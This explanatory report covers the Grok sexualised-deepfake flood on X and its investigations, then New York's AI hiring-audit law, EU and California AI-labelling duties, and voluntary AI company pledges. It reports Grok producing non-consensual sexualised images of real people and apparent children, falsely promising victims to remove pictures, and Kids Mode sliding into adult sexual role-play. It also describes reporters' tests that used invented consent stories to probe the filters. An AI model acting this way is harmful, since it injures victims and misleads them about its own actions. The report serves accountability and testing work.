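The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images, used AI to help classify them, and judged 12,995 to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how CCDH then scaled this up to about 4.6 million images in all:

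4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

Neither chance nor the two extra days can explain why CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the Times'. With a random sample this large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 images in either direction. Applying the Times' share of 41% to CCDH's 4.62 million images raises the Times' total from 1.8 million to only 1.9 million.

Both estimates can be right, because nearly all of the gap comes from what each group counted. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, tried this on 525,000 images, and checked a selection by hand. It described its result as conservative. CCDH also included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

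Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, the highest share of the three, yet Oh's hourly count of sexualised images is the lowest. If the 85% applies to the same day as that count, Grok would have posted about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times' total implies an average of more than 20,000. Oh may have collected only part of the account's output, or Grok may have posted less than average that day. Oh's count is still about 85 times the average of 79 an hour at five other leading websites for such material.

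None of these numbers counts victims, because one person can appear in many images and the definitions apply whether or not the person shown consented or exists. Some of the images presumably showed invented people, or users who had asked for a picture of themselves. But all three estimates also leave out whatever people made in private with the app and the website.

### Reports and removals during the flood

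X and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that they started their crisis procedure on 28 December. They searched for violating posts, removed some, and suspended users who repeatedly broke the rules. But they did not add technical restrictions until 8 January, and by then Grok had posted nearly all the images in the estimates above. The Commissioner called this response insufficient and too slow.

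Victims depended on X's reporting system. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that strangers had used Grok to put her in a bikini, and that she and her friends never got an answer to their reports. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation. Other victims told Fortune (2026) that X hadn't answered their reports either. People whose reports X handled well would have had less reason to talk to a journalist, so these accounts can't show how often the system failed.

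CCDH's sample, which gives a better indication for the most serious material, contained 101 sexualised images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of them were still accessible on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok made them. X or the users had taken down the rest, though some image files stayed online after the posts were gone.

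Some victims complained to Grok, which often apologised and promised to remove the pictures, but in many cases the pictures stayed up. A chatbot can promise to delete a post even if it isn't connected to the software that deletes posts, so its promises are not evidence that anyone has enforced a rule.

### What X announced in January

On 8 January, X limited image creation through the public Grok account to paying subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January, its safety team said in a statement quoted by DW that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This restriction would also apply to paying subscribers.

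The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also promised, in the same announcement, to block all Grok and X users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. X did not list those places, so an outsider who got a bikini picture from the app would have to determine the local law before they could say whether X had broken its promise.

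Most officials applauded the announcement. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called it "a welcome development", and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. But the European Commission said it would assess the changes, and on 26 January it opened an investigation into X.

There is good evidence of a large improvement on Grok's public account. The Canadian Commissioner cites the non-profit AI Forensics, which found that over half of more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share in its sample was close to 10%. Grok was also making fewer images overall by then, so the number of such images must have fallen by an even larger proportion than the share.

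However, most of that fall came before the announcement of 14 January, so the restrictions of 8 January are a more likely cause. Those restrictions still let paying subscribers create images, but xAI told the Commissioner that it had also begun blocking sexualised deepfakes on the public account that day. Part of the fall may have happened anyway, as users lost interest in the craze or began to worry about prosecution.

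Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that Grok's public account did not respond to most requests for bikini pictures but still produced pictures of women in some other close-fitting clothing. They also found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

### Reuters' two rounds of tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, tested how Grok handled requests to alter photographs of people without their consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how they uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed.

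| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Requests that produced sexualised images | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Such warnings should make a forbidden request easier for a filter to recognise, so ambiguous wording probably doesn't explain Grok's high rate.

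The reporters could not tell whether the lower rate in January's second round came from a change to Grok or from chance. xAI had known about the investigation for five days by then, which gave it time to adjust the product. The results may slightly overstate how well Grok's safeguards worked. When Grok produced no sexualised image, it sometimes gave no response, displayed a general error message, or made a picture of somebody else. An error message spares the victim on that occasion, but it doesn't show that a safeguard was working. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases.

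Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is the most damaging part of the investigation for xAI, because it shows that other companies could enforce a ban that xAI did not enforce in Grok. Reuters did not design its requests to measure how many harmless edits the rivals also reject.

How far these results contradict xAI depends on which statement it is held to. X's public promise about bikinis concerned the Grok account, and Reuters agreed that the account was no longer producing large numbers of such images. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which laws such as the American Take It Down Act could cover. xAI's written rule refers to "pornographic" depictions, so the company could argue that a picture of someone in swimwear does not break it.

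But xAI later told the Canadian Commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its measures against sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people to the private chatbot and the standalone products. The first round of tests began that same day, so some of the requests may have been made before the measures took effect. In the second round, two weeks later, two thirds of the requests still succeeded. Either the measures worked badly, or xAI used a much narrower definition of a sexualised deepfake than most people would.

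xAI did not explain. It answered Reuters' detailed questions with a standard message, "Legacy Media Lies."

### WIRED's findings in June

In April, after an NBC report, X's safety team said that it prohibits users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools "to undress real people". This statement covered all of X's tools, so it was broader than the January promise. It was also weaker, because X can prohibit such images while its tools still produce them.

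WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website in June. According to IBTimes UK, it found dozens of highly sexualised AI images and videos of prominent women, including a member of the US Congress. Some were cartoonish and others photorealistic. The companies did not respond to WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from the website, and X took down the matching links for breaking its rules.

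These findings are stronger evidence about hosting than about the filters. Grok's website didn't show when users had made the pictures, so some could have been older than the January restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days before. WIRED was looking for offending material among links that users had made public, and Grok keeps its creations private by default, so "dozens out of hundreds" is not a rate for the whole product. The speed of the removals suggests that the companies could have found and deleted the material earlier.

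WIRED also tried some of the problematic requests on other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another, so its perfect result in Reuters' January test did not hold for every kind of request.

Researchers who spoke to WIRED believed that the filters added since January had reduced the number of images that undress real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users on forums devoted to AI deepfakes were complaining about stricter moderation. These complaints are weak evidence, but they suggest that the filters had some effect. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for nearly a decade, thought that the companies had made some changes but still fell short of the other mainstream tools.

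### The Canadian Commissioner's report

On 11 June 2026, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by failing to get consent to use people's images in deepfakes and by launching the tool without proper safeguards. The companies disagreed, arguing that users are mainly responsible for what they generate and that the user is the one using any personal information in a deepfake. The Commissioner answered that the companies built, hosted and made money from the tool.

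According to the report, xAI had considered beforehand that someone might use Grok to create images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Given its existing safeguards, it rated the risk from occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low", but it didn't consider that many people might make them at once. It also didn't separately assess the public account, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach the same model. But the account changed the harm, because it posted each picture in a thread, often beneath the victim's own photograph, while a picture made in the app stays private unless the user shares it.

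X did not update its assessment until March 2026. It wrote that the events of December were evidence of "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The Commissioner rejected that conclusion.

In the same month, X reported that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not given the original total. The objection is serious because half of CCDH's three million images would still be 1.5 million. AI Forensics' results imply a larger fall, of at least four fifths, in the share of images with minimal clothing, but the two figures probably measure different things. For instance, if X counted the violations it detected, better detection would have raised the count and hidden part of the improvement. xAI gave no figures for the standalone products.

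By June the companies had added more measures. xAI told the Commissioner that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at recognising images of minors. It had stopped non-paying users from generating images and videos in the part of the standalone product built for that purpose. Both companies were also searching social media for violating content without waiting for complaints.

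The Commissioner welcomed these steps but concluded that the companies had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". The Commissioner's office relied on the companies' written statements and public sources and describes no tests of its own, so its report can't establish whether Grok's filters were still failing in June. The Commissioner places the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable because only they can examine what people make in private.

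### The promised reports and the November lawsuits

Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused, arguing that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) acknowledges that current law gives the Commissioner no power to order a suspension.

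The companies agreed to send the Commissioner quarterly reports, with statistics and supporting evidence, on how well their safeguards and complaints systems work. They also agreed to an annual audit by a qualified independent third party, covering all three ways of using Grok. Both commitments last until the problem is fully resolved. To keep them, the companies will have to supply the information their earlier statements lacked, including figures for the standalone products.

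If the quarters ran from the date of the findings, the first report was due in about September. By early December 2026, neither the companies nor the Commissioner appear to have published one. The companies may still have met the deadline, because they promised the reports to the Commissioner, not to the public. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted a similar report, its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. That report covers a different problem, and Ofcom has been investigating Grok separately.

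On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. The defendants included X and SpaceX, which had become the parent of xAI's group in February. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports the states' claim that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses them of removing industry-standard protections to win users. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Jones wrote in the complaint. The companies did not respond to a request for comment.

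No court has ruled on these allegations, which go further than the Canadian findings. The Commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator and faulted them for poor preparation, while Jones alleges a deliberate choice. To prove that, the states would need to show what the companies knew and decided before the launch. Each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other, so the cases could reveal internal figures on how often the filters failed, unless the companies settle first.

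xAI's parent company has already put a price on the affair. IBTimes UK reports that in May SpaceX told potential investors it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok. In the same document, it warned that Grok's more permissive modes carried a heightened risk of non-consensual imagery.

### Protections for minors

Nearly every provider bans sexual content involving children, and X describes its policy as "zero tolerance". CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which corresponds to about 23,000 across the whole period. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging from a picture whether someone is under 18 adds more error. AI Forensics reported a higher share, 2% of images compared with CCDH's 0.5%, but it counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, not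 only those in sexualised pictures.

Grok has a Kids Mode, which is supposed to keep unsuitable material out of its answers. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested it for its risk assessment *Grok and @grok on X*. With Kids Mode on, Grok still produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. In long conversations, "Good Rudi", a companion character meant for younger users, eventually began to answer in the voices of Grok's adult companions and let teenagers reach sexual role-play that xAI reserves for adults.

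An auditor who asked Good Rudi one question at a time could easily have missed this, because the restriction failed only as the conversation went on. Much as in January, when X restricted the public account but not the app, the company had restricted one part of the product while the material it meant to block remained available in another.

The findings show that Kids Mode can fail. A parent would also want to know how often it fails and how much it helps compared with ordinary Grok. Even a reliable mode protects only the children who use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of families switch it on, their children do 80% of their chatting on the protected account, and the mode blocks 90% of harmful answers there. If all children would otherwise meet harmful answers equally often, the mode would block 21.6% of those answers. A perfect filter would raise this only to 24%. Switching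 the mode on by default for every child would raise it to 72%, but xAI would then need a way to tell which users are children.

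## Disclosure laws: who complies and who checks

A company that breaks its own usage policy answers mainly to its customers and the press. A disclosure law, which requires people to disclose the use of AI or facts about it, adds a public authority that can investigate and seek fines. But the authority has to know whom the law covers, and some of these laws largely let companies judge that for themselves. New York City's law on hiring software, which has applied since July 2023, is the best-studied example. Academic researchers and state auditors have examined how it works.

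### Three duties for New York employers

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote. A program that ranks CVs could be one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for an employer that uses such a tool. The employer must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the latest results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

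The notice has to explain how a candidate can request a different selection process. However, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

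impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

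Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 meets the audit duty by publishing that figure, although it may then face a case under other discrimination laws. The law's supporters expected that once the results were public, job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would choose fairer tools.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

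The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on exclusively, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If another employer uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, the law doesn't apply, and its candidates have no right to an audit or a notice. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Candidates can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the decision.

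Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law does not cover them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio would help the plaintiffs. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may therefore advise their clients that breaking the law is safer than publishing the audit.

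The law also places its duties on employers, even though most lease their tools from software companies. Those companies hold the training data and technical details an auditor would need for a thorough test, and the city has no power over the many based elsewhere.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false matches.

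| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law.

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily all break the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the rules don't cover its tool. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might have kept its audit private or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. An employer with no visible notice might send notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Some of these explanations are breaches and others are not. The researchers call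 this uncertainty "null compliance".

A short calculation shows how little the 5% figure reveals. If u is the share of the 267 employers that the law covers, and all 14 that posted an audit are among them, the share of covered employers that posted one is:

14 / (267u)

If the law covers a tenth of the employers, about half of those covered posted an audit, but if it covers half of them, only about a tenth did. The true compliance rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and nobody outside the companies knows it. Some employers may also publish an audit as a precaution, so the 14 that posted one may include a few that the law does not cover.

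The researchers then asked the employers directly, with help from the magazine publisher and testing organisation Consumer Reports. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. That change may not have made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too. No law requires employers to measure or publish that bias.

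Even students trained in what to look for found the search frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered by the law. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply.

### Why the published audits look so good

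The audits in *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. These audits may underrepresent tools that put one group at a serious disadvantage. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below the threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

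Selective publication could easily produce such good results. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that auditors test 200 tools and half have ratios below 0.8. If employers publish 40% of the good results and 2% of the bad ones, 40 of the 42 published audits, or about 95%, will be good. The researchers can't prove that this happened, but they know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

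Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software probably falls outside the city's definition, so the gap between the two figures is another case of null compliance.

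Missing data can also change an audit's result. Many candidates don't state their sex or race, so the auditor can't place them in a group. In the earlier example, suppose the tool had also rejected another 20 applicants whose sex wasn't recorded. If they were all women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If they were all men, it would rise to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put a tool below the threshold.

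Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio calculated from very few people is unreliable. In the audits that the Cornell team examined, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results. Without the researchers' archive, it would be hard to tell whether a tool had become fairer.

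### The city's checks and the state's

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a December 2025 report, called its enforcement "ineffective".

The most direct evidence came from repeating one of the department's checks. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, a gap too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Seventeen potential violations doesn't mean that 17 of the 32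 companies broke the law, since one company can have several problems and the state's auditors did not have the final say on whether any of them was a violation.

The department has a formal workbook for investigations and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help. According to DLA Piper, it used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

The choice of companies was a more basic weakness. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and left out employers that used a covered tool but published nothing.

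DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. In one case the city told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. Candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and many learn of it only from the employer's notice. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that sends the notice but makes a mistake in its audit.

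*Null Compliance* says DCWP has no power under the law to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP's own review of 32 companies, which did not depend on complaints about them, suggests that the Comptroller was right.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The point about resources may be fair, but the claim about non-compliance is weak because the department had looked only at companies that published audits, and most of the test complaints had been misrouted.

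Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office and stronger reviews of bias audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified, though it might look at some of them. These refusals matter more than their number suggests because the department will still rely mainly on complaints, which is the main reason employers that disclose nothing escape attention.

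### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

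This gives DCWP a better chance of finding employers that stay silent, but it is not yet evidence that more of them comply. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes first initiatives on consumer fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could address whether the disclosure law has changed how employers treat people, which the bias audits leave open.

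Other states have borrowed selectively from Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates but drops the compulsory bias audit. Courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested its tool. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 and also prohibits any use of AI in employment decisions that has a discriminatory effect, so an employer can't comply just by disclosing a biased result. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on the notices.

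### What the EU and California have required since August 2026

Laws on AI-made content have a similar coverage problem on a much larger scale. Two of the most important began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers both the companies that provide AI systems and the people and organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. California's AI Transparency Act mainly covers the largest providers.

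| Duty | Who has to act | Content | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: mark output so that software can detect it as AI-made | Providers of generators | Images, audio, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU: disclose that a deepfake is AI-made | Deployers, except individuals acting privately | Images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: disclose that AI wrote or altered a text on a matter of public interest | Deployers, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | Text | 2 August 2026 |
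| California: add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. It does not require a visible label on everything AI makes. A company can publish an AI drawing of an obviously unreal dragon without one, for example, although the generator still has to mark the file. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

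California's law is narrower but in one respect easier to check, because anyone can look for a provider's detection tool and try it. In the August 2026 census by Indicator and WITNESS, seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. A missing detector is a clearer sign of a possible breach than a missing notice in New York, because the California law's coverage depends on the number of users and not on how a company describes its own decisions. The companies still hold the exact user numbers, so outsiders can't always be sure that a smaller one has passed the threshold. California can seek $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, and a 2025 amendment extends the law to large online platforms from January 2027.

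### The four-month grace period

The EU set the later date for older systems in the AI Omnibus, a law the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to mark their output, while newer ones had to do so immediately. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, stresses that the delay did not cover the other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

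The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so tests made earlier that autumn can serve as a second baseline but not as a measure of how many older generators obey the law. When Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September that Luma's files carried no machine-readable metadata, the company may not have been breaking the law, because an older system still had ten weeks left to comply. The same applies to any other established generator whose files they tested.

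Auditors will also have to consider each picture's age. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law does not require marks on content already in circulation before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends adding them where technically feasible. An unmarked picture usually carries no reliable record of its date, so someone who finds one on Instagram in 2027 may be unable to tell whether a provider broke the law or the picture predates the requirement.

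Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the exemption for private individuals could apply to a large share of the people who make and share AI content on social media. To establish that an unlabelled post breaks the deepfake rule, an auditor must show that AI made or altered it, that it could pass for authentic, and that the person responsible was not acting privately. The auditor can often judge the first two from the post, but the third depends on who the person is and why they posted it. Null compliance is therefore likely to be common under Article 50 as well.

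### How well a mark has to work

Under Article 50, marks must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable, but only to the extent that technology, costs and the type of content allow. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) objects that the Act names possible methods, such as watermarks and metadata, but no formats or ways to measure those qualities. For instance, OpenAI's detector finds the company's text watermark much more often in Spanish than in Romanian, but the Act sets no minimum detection rate.

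Lawmakers have good reasons to leave numerical targets out of a law. Methods change quickly, and a target that is easy to reach for photographs may be impossible for a two-line text message. A fixed target could also encourage providers to do well on the official test and neglect everything else. But without one, a provider and a regulator can disagree about whether the same detection rate complies with the law.

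Nemecek and colleagues add that Article 50 does not require a shared test, an independent audit, or a detector outside the provider's control. They warn that marking could become a "compliance ritual". A provider could mark every file with a signal that hardly anyone can check, which is the same risk of means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

*Watermarking* (2026) proposes technical certificates as a partial solution. A certificate would list the types of content, lengths, languages and alterations for which a watermark works, along with the error rates. It might state that a detector finds 80% of watermarked English passages of at least 200 tokens with 1% false positives, without covering shorter ones. An outsider with access to the detector could then test a specific claim, which is much easier than testing whether a watermark is "effective".

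### Signing the EU's code

The EU's main practical guidance is a voluntary code of practice. Its first section contains rules for providers on marking and detecting content, and its second contains rules for deployers on labelling deepfakes and certain texts. About 190 organisations had signed at least one section by the end of July 2026. Another published figure, 82, covers the signatories of only one section.

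Both totals are now out of date. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 103 signatories for the first section and 219 for the second, but only 266 organisations in all, so 56 must have signed both. Nemecek and colleagues' count of roughly 190 signatories committed to providing detection systems includes many that signed only the section on labelling.

The figure of 103 is not a count of AI generators, because companies that sell marking or detection software can also sign the first section. About half of all signatories in July were small or recent companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and together they probably account for far more AI content than most of the other signatories combined. xAI and Midjourney are not on the November list. They still have to obey Article 50, and their absence does not show that they are breaking it.

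The European Commission says that enforcement for companies that sign the code will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that choose other methods have to convince national market surveillance authorities, case by case, that those methods are adequate. *Watermarking* points out that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance and does not create a legal presumption of it. Somebody therefore has to test signatories' products to find out whether they are doing what they promised.

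### A baseline from before the law

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%). Nine (18%) had visible labels for deepfakes.

For each system, the researchers read the documentation and any available code. They also generated images with a neutral prompt and with one that clearly asked for a deepfake, then checked the images for marks. A system could pass the test for machine-readable marking if they detected a mark or if the provider's documentation said it used one. This was reasonable because outsiders can't detect many watermarks without the provider's key, but the 38% may include documented marks that don't work. The researchers could also have missed watermarks that providers never mentioned.

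Article 50 places the duty to disclose a deepfake on the deployer, and the person who publishes the image can add a label later, so a generator that adds no visible label is not necessarily breaking the law. The researchers also did not judge whether each picture would legally count as a deepfake. The 18% is therefore best understood as the share of tools that label such images without relying on the user to do it.

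In September 2026, 11 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made had readable Content Credentials. That 65% is well above the earlier 38%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later test covered far fewer tools and looked at files, not documentation. Marking may well have improved, but much of the difference could come from testing better-known products. A fair comparison would test the original 50 generators again with the same prompts and report separately on any that had closed. The least-known generators deserve the most attention, since they were furthest behind and journalists scrutinize them least.

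### Undisclosed AI in Meta's advertisements

A business that pays for an advertisement is not acting privately, so advertising avoids one of the difficulties with ordinary social media posts. In October 2026, a company that sells AI-detection software published a study of advertisements on Meta's platforms. Its software flagged 3,379 advertising files as AI-made, of which only two (0.06%) carried an AI disclosure.

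The company has a commercial interest in this result, since customers have more reason to buy detection software if voluntary disclosure fails. Its detector may also have flagged some files made without AI, but those errors can't plausibly explain such a low disclosure rate. Even if nine out of ten flags were wrong, about 338 of the files would be AI-made, and two disclosures would be only 0.6% of them.

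The study is much weaker as evidence that advertisers broke the law. Article 50 requires them to disclose deepfakes, not every use of AI, so a cartoon mascot or an obviously artificial background needs no label. The rule also applies only to advertising covered by EU law. A researcher with no commercial interest in the result could settle much of this by taking a random sample of the flagged files, confirming with the advertisers how they made them, and judging which ones a viewer could mistake for a real person, object or event. The share of those files that carried a disclosure would be a compliance rate. Nobody has yet been able to calculate one for employers in New York.

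## Voluntary pledges and company safety frameworks

Usually nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary pledge, whereas New York can fine an employer that hides a covered hiring tool. Outsiders may also struggle to establish that a company broke a pledge, because most of the promised conduct takes place inside the company. Product features are easier to check because an auditor can, for example, upload an AI image and see whether a label appears.

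The wording of pledges often makes them harder to test. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that technology companies promised in Munich to take "reasonable precautions" against AI tools being used to disrupt elections. A company that did very little could still call its precautions reasonable, so no evidence could clearly show that it had broken the promise.

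The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 vary in how easy they are to check. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is too vague to check. They also agreed to include AI systems in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Anyone can check this second commitment by reading a programme's rules.

### Scoring the White House commitments

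Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies made the same commitments that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the original text. Each of the 16 companies got a point for every item it had done, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024.

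The researchers had to set their own standard for vague items. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Many more companies would probably have passed if naming a team had been enough, so the low count partly reflects the researchers' choice. The bug bounty item needed much less interpretation, and half of the companies earned no points on the commitment that contains it.

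| Item | Companies credited, of 16 | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | Companies have a commercial reason to publish this |
| Take part in a forum for sharing information | 16 | All had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Share information with government | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their models |
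| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Google and Inflection described their teams' role or powers |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Only Anthropic mentioned one |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No company published enough evidence |

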